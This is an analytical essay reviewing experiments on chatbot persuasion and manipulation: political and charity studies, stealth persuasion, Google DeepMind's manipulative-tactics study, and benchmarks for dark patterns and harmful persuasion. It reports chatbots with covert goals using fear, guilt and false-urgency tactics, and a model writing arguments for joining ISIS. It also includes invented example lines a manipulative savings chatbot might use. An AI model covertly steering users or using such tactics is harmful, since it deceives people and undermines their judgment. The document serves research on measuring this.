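In the largest experiments of 2025 and 2026, one conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade moved people's political views by roughly 4 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. When a chatbot instead slipped its arguments into everyday use over eight weeks, views hardly moved. These experiments measure persuasion rather than manipulation, because the ratings show how much people's views changed but not why.

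### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the study from the first section that compared conversations with single messages. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model had a stance to argue for and one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

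A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points more than the control condition did, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok 3 and 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the gap between them most likely comes from OpenAI's further training of the later one. Size mattered less, as a tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training went with only 1.6 extra points across all the models.

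The researchers also trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's belief, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, the same level as the older GPT-4o. A forecast can help pick slightly more persuasive replies on average even if it is too rough to show what happened to one saver, as the PUPPET forecasts were.

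Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and others had training that used demographic and political information. These methods added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Knowing that a user is ten years from retirement might help a savings chatbot more, because it bears directly on the decision, but these results give no reason to expect a large effect.

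Supplying facts and evidence was the most successful strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from psychology did worse than that basic instruction: recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but this estimate is very uncertain because it comes from comparing only a handful of strategies.

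Costello and colleagues found something similar with conspiracy theories. Their chatbot lowered belief much less when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. When they let it supply facts but did not tell it to persuade, it still lowered belief by 11.6 points.

However, the factual claims that persuade people may be false. In the British study, the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The experiment can't show whether the false claims were what persuaded people, but it does show that training a chatbot only to change opinions may make it less truthful.

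### Voters in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant's chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for one of the top two candidates.

In an American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The experiment had more than 2,000 participants. The shift was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

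David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told the news agency AFP that about one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. Some of them might have switched anyway, and Rand noted that the study measured voting intentions rather than actual votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real political setting, according to Nature Asia (2025).

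Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements, in a study of 19,145 people and seven models. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. These comparisons measure the effect on people who have had the conversation or watched the advertisement. But a campaign can show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, whereas a chatbot only affects people who are willing to talk to it. A chatbot with four times the effect of an advertisement would still change fewer opinions overall if it reached a tenth as many people.

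### Chatbots against human persuaders

Older comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave very mixed results. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Language models and people were therefore about equally persuasive on average, though this doesn't show how persuasive either was. About 76% of the variation between the results was beyond what chance differences between samples would explain.

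The studies differed in ways that could explain why their results varied. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages, five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and one study had nearly half of all the participants. None of the three factors tested (model, format and topic) significantly explained the variation alone. Together they accounted for 82% of it, but with only 12 results, much of that fit could be due to chance.

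In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) interprets the meta-analysis as explaining why newer models now persuade better than people in live conversation. That may well be right, but the evidence comes mainly from later experiments.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with online workers who could earn a bonus for persuading well. Both tried to persuade people to choose particular quiz answers, and Claude was more persuasive. But people who don't know the answer to a quiz question have little reason to resist, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs that people have held for years.

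*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with much stronger human opponents. In total, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals and rated their agreement with it before and after. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

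All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

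| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in points above control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the individual human persuaders reliably beat the AI average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

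The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

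Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A persuader could therefore change opinions by giving people many good reasons or by giving them more claims than they could check, and the opinion ratings would look the same.

The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they addressed and had to type every word, so the results don't show how AI compares with human persuasion in general. A friend, or a canvasser on a doorstep, might do better. Still, the result is hard to attribute to weak opponents, since the persuaders were not randomly chosen online workers.

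### Giving money

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after their conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve, and others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

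The money was real, though people may part with a bonus they have just received more easily than with their savings. The instructions also mattered. In their earlier experiments on petitions and donations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models and types of conversation that changed attitudes more also tended to leave people feeling they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87). But conversations packed with information did less to produce political action.

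### How long the effects last

Most of the measured effect fades, though some can last for months. After one month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British participants remained. Rand later put the remaining share at around half for British participants and a third for Americans.

The longest follow-up comes from the expert-persuader study. In September 2026, its researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 people who had discussed a policy with an AI or a human 5 to 10 months earlier. They also gave people from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus and the same choice as before.

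*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is a much smaller study of moral judgements, with around 50 people in its analysis. The difference between the persuasive and the neutral chatbot was 0.11 on an index of persuasion immediately after the conversation and 0.13 two weeks later. The sample is too small to show whether the effect grew, held steady or shrank.

| Outcome | Delay | What remained |
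|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | Two weeks | An effect of similar size, in a small sample |
| British political attitudes after talking to GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| British policy opinions after talking to newer models | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| The same opinions after talking to human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | No detectable effect |
| A new donation to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

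The long follow-up is some evidence that opinions really changed, because people who answered only to please the researchers would probably not keep their new ratings for months. It also suggests that one conversation rarely changes opinions permanently.

How much it matters whether a persuasive effect lasts depends on when people have to act. An election campaign's effect has to last until polling day. If a chatbot persuades a hurried saver to move his money into a fund, the effect has to last only until he makes the transfer that same evening. The money may still be in the fund the following month, even if his enthusiasm has faded.

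### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Almost all of these experiments required people to sit through a conversation with a persuader. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and note that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. In ordinary use, people choose what to talk about and can ignore a remark or close the window.

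Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks:

1. The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The chatbot did not reveal this aim.
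2. A second group used an unmodified chatbot.
3. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If we assume that ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the attitude shifts were less than 1 point and 9 points on a slider, so the open conversation worked about as well as those in the survey experiments.

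The stealth effect may be zero, but the result is also compatible with an effect as large as 0.12 standard deviations. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between two of them would typically be off by about 0.04 standard deviations (√(2/1,053)), or somewhat less after allowing for people's earlier views. Even an effect of 0.12 is only a third of the effect of one open conversation, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the stealth and open effects.

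The most natural explanation is low exposure, since few people may ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy in any eight-week period. The average could have come from about 9% of participants raising the policy, if each of them moved by 0.36 and kept the whole effect. It could also have come from everyone raising it and moving about a tenth as much. The first possibility would be much more worrying, because it would mean that hidden persuasion works well on the people it reaches. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure how often the policy came up and how much the chatbot argued when it did.

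Stealthy arguments may also persuade less because they get less attention. An openly persuasive conversation stays on one subject for several minutes, while a stealthy argument has to fit inside an answer to some other question. At the rate in the 2025 British study, two additional claims would be associated with only 0.6 points more persuasion. That rate is a correlation from a different setting, so it is a rough guide at best, but it shows how an argument made in passing could have little effect.

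Other explanations fit the gap less well. A general unwillingness to talk to chatbots can't explain it, because random assignment should have spread unwilling people across all three groups. Unwillingness to discuss this policy might still contribute, because people in the stealth group could avoid the subject, whereas the open conversation was about it.

People could be persuaded on this topic, since one conversation moved opinions considerably. If the custom-built chatbot argued less well than the one in the open conversation, that could explain part of the gap. But the models in the 2025 British study differed by a few points, too little to suggest a tenfold difference between two capable chatbots.

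The stealth effect could also have faded before it was measured. Someone who discussed the policy in the first week had most of two months to drift back toward their earlier view, while the open conversations took place at the end.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for political persuasion through a general-purpose chatbot. It is less convincing where someone other than the user starts the conversation, or where the user has already brought up the subject the operator cares about.

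### Who starts the conversation

Some American campaigns now start these conversations by texting voters, and an AI system continues the exchange if they reply. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Marty Santalucia of the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections and had over 35,000 conversations. That is about 12 conversations for every 1,000 texts, although he was struck by how readily people engage. If each conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average effect per text would be about 0.1 points.

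Santalucia also says that his firm trained its AI to deep canvass, a strategy that did worse in the British experiments than simply telling the AI to persuade. The firm's training may work better than the researchers' prompt did, and listening may have other uses for a campaign, such as learning what voters care about. The number of conversations alone doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

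Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion and available to every campaign and intelligence agency, we should see its effects by now, and that we don't. Simon similarly thinks it may be harder to turn persuasive ability into real influence than to demonstrate that ability.

Reports on the midterms fit this view. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, sponsors spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly on the Republican side, but the Democrats won comfortably. Three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles.

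However, these reports are fairly weak evidence about conversations. An AI-generated video advertisement doesn't involve a conversation, and a covert account that nobody follows is no test of persuasion. The Democrats' victory also doesn't show how the vote would have gone without the advertisements. A shift of a point or two would be very difficult to detect in an election result, especially if several campaigns were pushing in different directions.

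Reaching people should be easier in commerce. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a conversational shopping agent. A fifth of the books were sponsored, but participants didn't know this. Everyone had come to choose a book, so the agent could discuss books from the start, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up.

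As with the shopping agent, the hurried saver who uses the savings chatbot raises the subject himself, wants a recommendation and is ready to act on it. He might be reluctant to discuss politics with a chatbot for even a minute. Kalla's result is therefore a poor guide to how far a chatbot with hidden sales instructions would move him.

### Small averages and large numbers of users

People can accept that persuasive AI has a small average effect in ordinary use and still worry about it. One argument is that even a small average effect can influence many people when a chatbot has many users. If the stealth effect really were 1 percentage point, a chatbot with 10 million users could change the answers of about 100,000 of them on one policy.

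But Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. An operator who wanted to help one side would use it only on that side's opponents. If they made up half the users, that would be about 50,000 people. Competing chatbots might also cancel some of each other's effect. A single dominant company would face less competition, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the firms controlling the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for.

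A widely used chatbot can influence opinions without anyone planning a campaign. In the voice conversations about feminism in *The AI's Poker Face*, participants' views shifted relative to the control group's even when the model had no instruction to take a side. The study required these participants to discuss feminism, so it doesn't show how often such shifts happen in ordinary use. But it suggests that looking only for persuasive instructions in system prompts would miss some influence.

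Repetition is a second reason for concern. A chatbot might renew a fading effect by returning to the subject, or move someone gradually in steps too small to notice. The eight-week experiment is the best evidence against a large cumulative effect, but its strength depends on how many stealthy arguments people received. If most received one or none, the experiment hardly tested repetition. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured.

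A third concern is that a few people may be much easier to influence than the rest. The expert-persuader study offers only mild support for this. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, and it was positive in nearly every subgroup. But the participants had volunteered for a survey, and these figures measure AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect. The study doesn't show how a chatbot would affect someone who relies on it for company or is desperate to recover lost money.

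Averages from general samples could easily miss such people. Suppose a chatbot moved 2% of its users (the share of vulnerable users in the simulated therapy experiment described earlier) by 30 points and didn't move anyone else. The average change would be 0.6 points, or 0.024 standard deviations on a slider with a standard deviation of 25. That is smaller than the 0.034 standard deviations Kalla measured. His result doesn't suggest that this happened, but it can't rule it out.

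## Do manipulative tactics show that anyone was manipulated?

Counting guilt trips in a chatbot's replies is much easier than finding out whether they changed anyone's mind. If models that used more manipulative tactics also changed more minds, developers could estimate the danger from transcripts alone, without exposing anyone to manipulation. The best test of this idea so far is the Google DeepMind study that included the finance experiment described earlier. Akbulut and colleagues got a model to use manipulative tactics more than three times as often in conversations about public policy, but about the same share of people changed their minds.

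### Two prompts and six cards

The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the American policy experiment, people considered federal funding for public broadcasters, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance) or police use of live facial recognition. Participants rated their support for a policy, or their preference between two funds or two food supplements, from 0 to 100. They then went through one of three conditions and gave a second rating.

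1. **Tactics requested.** People had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model since superseded. Its system prompt gave it a covert goal, such as turning the person against the policy, and told it to use specific manipulative tactics.
2. **Covert goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal, but the prompt did not ask for manipulative tactics. It also told the model not to invent information or deceive anyone.
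3. **Cards.** People turned over six one-sided cards instead of talking to the model.

The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each condition and measured four outcomes. The first was a strengthened belief, which applied to people who began neutral or on the side that the model or cards favoured. They had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who supported a policy at 60 had to reach 80. The second was a flipped belief, which applied to people who began on the other side and crossed 50. The third was a commitment that cost nothing, such as agreeing to sign a petition or asking to see an adviser, and the fourth was one that cost part of the participant's bonus.

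### Eight tactics and a judge

The researchers chose eight tactics from a longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues. Outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics advised them on which ones most threaten people's ability to deliberate. The examples in this table are invented.

| Tactic | Definition in brief | What a savings chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one | "Cash savings will be worthless when you retire." |
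| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel they have done wrong, or will by not acting | "Your children will pay for your caution." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an outside group bad traits or unfair blame | "Bankers want people like you to stay poor." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining trust in the people or institutions that inform someone | "You can't believe what newspapers write about funds." |
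| Doubt in perception | Undermining trust in one's own judgment, abilities or memory | "You're remembering the last crash wrongly." |
| False promise | Offering a very unlikely reward that the speaker can't guarantee | "You'll double your money by Christmas." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms | "Everyone your age has already switched." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone with a time limit or a shortage | "This fund closes to new savers tonight." |

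A language-model judge then identified the tactics in each reply from the policy conversations. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the prompt requested tactics, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common.

These rates are per reply, and a person reads several replies in one conversation. If tactics occurred at random across replies, someone who read five would have about an 84% chance of seeing at least one tactic at the higher rate and a 37% chance at the lower (1 − 0.697⁵ and 1 − 0.912⁵). Tactics probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures.

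Some of the definitions depend on facts that a transcript may not contain. For example, an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and blame counts only if it is unfair. A judge reading only the conversation could not tell whether the savings sentence was true or invented.

### How reliable was the judge?

Akbulut and colleagues first tested the judge on clear examples, which university experts had labelled as containing a tactic or not. The judge's labels matched the experts' 94.8% of the time. When it reported a tactic, it was right 92.8% of the time (its precision), and it found 93.8% of the tactics present (its recall).

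The second test used harder examples. For each tactic, the researchers took up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions. The judge's accuracy was only 57.3%, and its precision was 69.9%.

The human labels for these cases were not a reliable standard either. Experts labelled a small sample of the harder examples, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay labellers. The researchers suggest that the judge's labels reflected a more stable idea of the tactics than the lay labels did. But 0.15 is also close to chance, so it seems more likely that nobody had a settled idea of what counted in borderline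 cases.

Wrong labels matter most when tactics are rare. If the three figures from the clear examples all describe one pooled set, the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the examples with no tactic. At the same error rate on real replies, about half of those it flagged in the covert-goal condition would be false alarms. The true share is probably lower, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was just helping someone reach a decision. False alarms at these rates can't explain the gap between 8.8% and 30.3%, so the prompt that requested tactics almost certainly produced more of them.

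### More tactics, but similar outcomes

The table shows the percentage of eligible people who met each measure, with the odds ratio against the cards in brackets.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Tactics requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
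| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
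| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In the policy experiments, both versions of the chatbot changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the cards did. The small difference in donations could be due to chance. None of the four outcomes differed reliably between the two versions, although one had used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies as the other.

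The extra tactics may still have had an effect. The flip rate was between 3 and 4 percentage points higher when the model was told to use them, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true difference could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of almost 10. The tactics may also have taken space from facts, which worked best in the British political experiments. A tactic could then help slightly but displace facts that would have helped more.

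Across all three subjects, the two chatbots differed reliably in three of the 12 comparisons. The one told to use manipulative tactics strengthened more beliefs in finance, and strengthened and flipped more preferences in health. The largest of these differences was in flipped health preferences, at 55% versus 41%, which might seem to show that manipulation works.

The tactics may not be the reason. The researchers had validated the judge only on policy, so it scored only those conversations, and its results don't show how often tactics appeared in the health ones. The two prompts also differed in other ways; for example, the covert-goal prompt told the model not to deceive anyone. Participants rated the health chatbot with this prompt 2.8 out of 5 for how knowledgeable it was, compared with 3.3 for the one told to use tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in safeguards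 on health made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. Perhaps the prompt to use tactics simply produced a livelier chatbot with more to say.

Participants seem to have barely noticed the extra tactics in the policy conversations. They rated the chatbot's balance and objectivity at an average of 3.5 out of 5 when the model was prompted to use tactics and 3.7 when it wasn't. Both averages are above the midpoint, even though the model was instructed to argue for one side in both cases.

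### Fear and guilt went with less change

The researchers also compared conversations that contained a particular tactic with those that didn't. People were less likely to move toward the model's position, or to act in line with it, when the conversation included appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it included othering or doubt about their environment. (The researchers corrected these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.)

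These results don't show that fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers did not randomly assign guilt trips to conversations. What people wrote may have affected when the model used them. If the wary saver kept refusing, the model might try guilt in its fourth reply, while a saver who agreed at once would never see a guilt trip. Guilt would then be correlated with failure even if it had no effect or helped a little.

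The positive correlations have the same problem. Someone who complains that newspapers can't be trusted may prompt the model to cast more doubt on them, and may already have been open to the model's argument. The policy under discussion could also matter, because appeals to fear fit facial recognition better than funding for broadcasters, and people may hold firmer views on one than on the other.

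Some of the correlations could also be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. With four tactics and four outcomes, there were 16 tests, and we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold even if no tactic were related to any outcome. The overall lack of a clear link between tactics and outcomes is easier to believe, because flags for manipulative language did not predict the size of belief change in PUPPET either.

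### Subjects, countries and petitions

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the comparison with the cards, as they partly acknowledge. The cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs in finance but 58% of preferences in health. The chatbot told to use tactics had an odds ratio of 4.76 in finance, and to match that in health it would have had to strengthen about 87% of preferences. Its raw percentage was higher in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but that comparison isn't fair either, because choosing a supplement is a different decision from dividing up a sum of money. The researchers' advice to test a model in each area where people will use it is sensible whichever ranking is right.

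Results also differed widely between countries. Indian participants differed reliably from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

However, these comparisons combined all three conditions, including the cards. They show that people in different countries changed their minds and took action at different rates, but not that the chatbot had different effects on them. If Indian participants were more willing to sign any petition, for instance, more of them would sign after either the cards or the chatbot, even if the chatbot's advantage over the cards was the same in every country. To test whether the chatbot's effect varied, the researchers would have to compare it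 with the cards within each country, then compare those differences across countries. The policies and funds also differed between countries, so nationality was not the only thing that varied.

Changed beliefs could also explain much of the petition result. Participants saw a petition that matched their own final view, and a signature counted only if that view was also the one the model or cards had favoured. A chatbot could therefore collect more counted signatures by changing more beliefs, without making anyone more willing to act. If everyone who began neutral or on the favoured side finished on it, about 77% of people would have ended on that side after talking to the chatbot told to use tactics, compared with 69% after reading the cards. That difference alone would explain about 4 of the 7 percentage points between the two groups' signing rates.

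As defined, the money measure in finance counts people who staked their bonus on their own final strategy, whichever fund that strategy favoured. A participant who rejected the chatbot's advice, felt surer of her own plan and staked a dollar on it would therefore count as a success for the chatbot.

### Tests that need no human participants

Many tests of manipulation look only at what models write. The Google DeepMind study included one in which a second language model played the participant. The judge found tactics in 64.5% of replies when the prompt requested them and in 22.3% when it gave only a covert goal, both more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how simulated and real participants behave. The simulation also allowed them to push the model harder than would have been acceptable with real people. It ranked the two prompts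 correctly but greatly overestimated how often real users saw the tactics.

DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, was an early attempt to test models for dark patterns, a term that comes from the design of websites and apps that trick people. It has 660 prompts in six categories, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and trying to keep users talking. The models tested, which are now old, showed these behaviours in 48% of tests on average. The overall score doesn't measure manipulation alone, because one category is producing harmful content, which may not involve manipulating the user.

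Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has a newer Dark Patterns benchmark. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on it in a report dated 12 November 2026. This score can't be meaningfully compared with the 30.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, because the two tests use different prompts and Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to manipulate people.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the behaviours it counts are manipulative. An outside test is still useful because most public data on model safety comes from the developers themselves, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind's study, for example, tested a Google model.

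Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduces one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research group FAR.AI. Many leading models complied with requests to persuade someone on harmful topics, from conspiracy theories to terrorism. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, wrote both empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS.

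This test measures whether a model will try to persuade someone on a harmful topic. A model that tries to recruit for ISIS may convince nobody, and a far more persuasive model may refuse to try. The attempt is objectionable because of its aim, whatever tactics the model uses. A calm, evidence-based argument for a harmful cause would count as an attempt but might contain none of Google DeepMind's eight tactics. A guilt trip about going to the dentist would use one of those tactics, but the topic isn't harmful.

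### When nobody asks for persuasion

A model may also use persuasive techniques without being told to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for this in 6,000 simulated conversations. They turned 40 Reddit posts from forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions. They combined each question with 15 styles of user response and five models, and ran every combination with and without an instruction to be persuasive. Another language model then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

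Of the 7,657 replies labelled for spontaneous persuasion, 7,654 contained at least one technique. Google DeepMind's judge flagged only 1.9% when a model was simply helping someone decide, but it used a very different list of techniques. In the Reddit-based conversations, the most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of replies. Encouraging the user and inviting the user to reflect also counted. Almost any helpful answer to a request for advice would contain one of these.

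The researchers also labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts and found a technique in 63.4% of them. The commenters used logical appeals less often (22.6%) than the models, but they used more appeals to negative emotion, and only they made threats. The models would therefore look worse than the people if we judged manipulation by the total number of techniques, but better if we counted only threats. Chatbots' replies also tend to be long, which gives them more room for techniques.

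Two expert annotators independently labelled 53 of the models' replies. Their agreement, measured with kappa (another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.85 when common techniques counted for more and 0.60 when all techniques counted equally, so they probably agreed less on the rare ones. Models rarely used time pressure, which is one of the techniques most relevant to manipulation.

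When the prompt told the models to be persuasive, they used more framing, which presents information in a way that favours one view. They also invited the user to reflect in only 3.7% of replies, down from about 21%. This drop could matter for manipulation, because a chatbot that encourages reflection less often engages people's judgment differently. But a count of bad tactics would miss this omission. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone, and their simulated users had no real beliefs to change.

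### What a count of tactics is good for

Process harm doesn't depend on whether the user was persuaded, so a count of tactics can be direct evidence of it, but only if the list contains the right tactics. Google DeepMind's list of eight doesn't include flattery, false statistics or leaving out a fund's fees. The true sentence about savings that the company chose to frighten people might therefore go undetected. The list's definition of "doubt in environment" doesn't require the doubt to be unjustified, so it could also flag a chatbot for honestly warning a saver about a fraudulent investment website. A simple count also gives a mild remark about what other people do the same weight as an attempt to make someone doubt her own memory.

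These problems matter less when developers compare two versions of a model using the same prompts, judge and list. If the newer version uses guilt trips twice as often, they have a good reason to find out why before releasing it. They can also check whether a model will manipulate people when a business tells it to. Gemini 3 Pro did so in nearly a third of its replies, although results from prompts that ask for manipulation are weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary users.

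Counting tactics cannot replace measuring efficacy, and efficacy is an imperfect guide to harm. In a post published with the study, Google DeepMind (2026) describes harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. But in the finance experiment, the model argued for the steadier fund with some participants and the riskier one with others. If it argued for the steadier fund and a participant moved her money there, the move counted toward the model's efficacy, whether or not it was bad for her.

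Suppose a developer reduced the share of replies flagged for manipulative tactics from 30.3% to 8.8%. Users would face much less guilt and fear, but that would not show that the model had become much less able to change minds, because the two chatbots in the policy experiments changed views at similar rates.

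## Can a test tell manipulation from honest persuasion?

In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, one chatbot used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as another but changed about as many minds. A count of tactics and an average effect are therefore not enough to show whether a chatbot manipulated people. A researcher could also check whether people's beliefs became more accurate, whether they chose worse options, whether the change lasted after they learned the chatbot's aim or heard counterarguments, and whether it went further than the evidence justified. These checks rest on different accounts of manipulation, so the same conversation can pass one and fail another.

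### Do beliefs move toward the truth?

On trickery accounts, a manipulator leads someone into a mistake, and a false belief is the easiest mistake to detect. An accuracy test needs statements that researchers can check, users' ratings of those statements before and after the conversation, and a comparison group. The chatbot fails if its users end up further from the truth than the comparison group.

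*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, that can serve as an accuracy test. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a rise in belief was nearly always a move away from the truth.

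The table shows the average change in belief, in points. All the models except the one told to be accurate had permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
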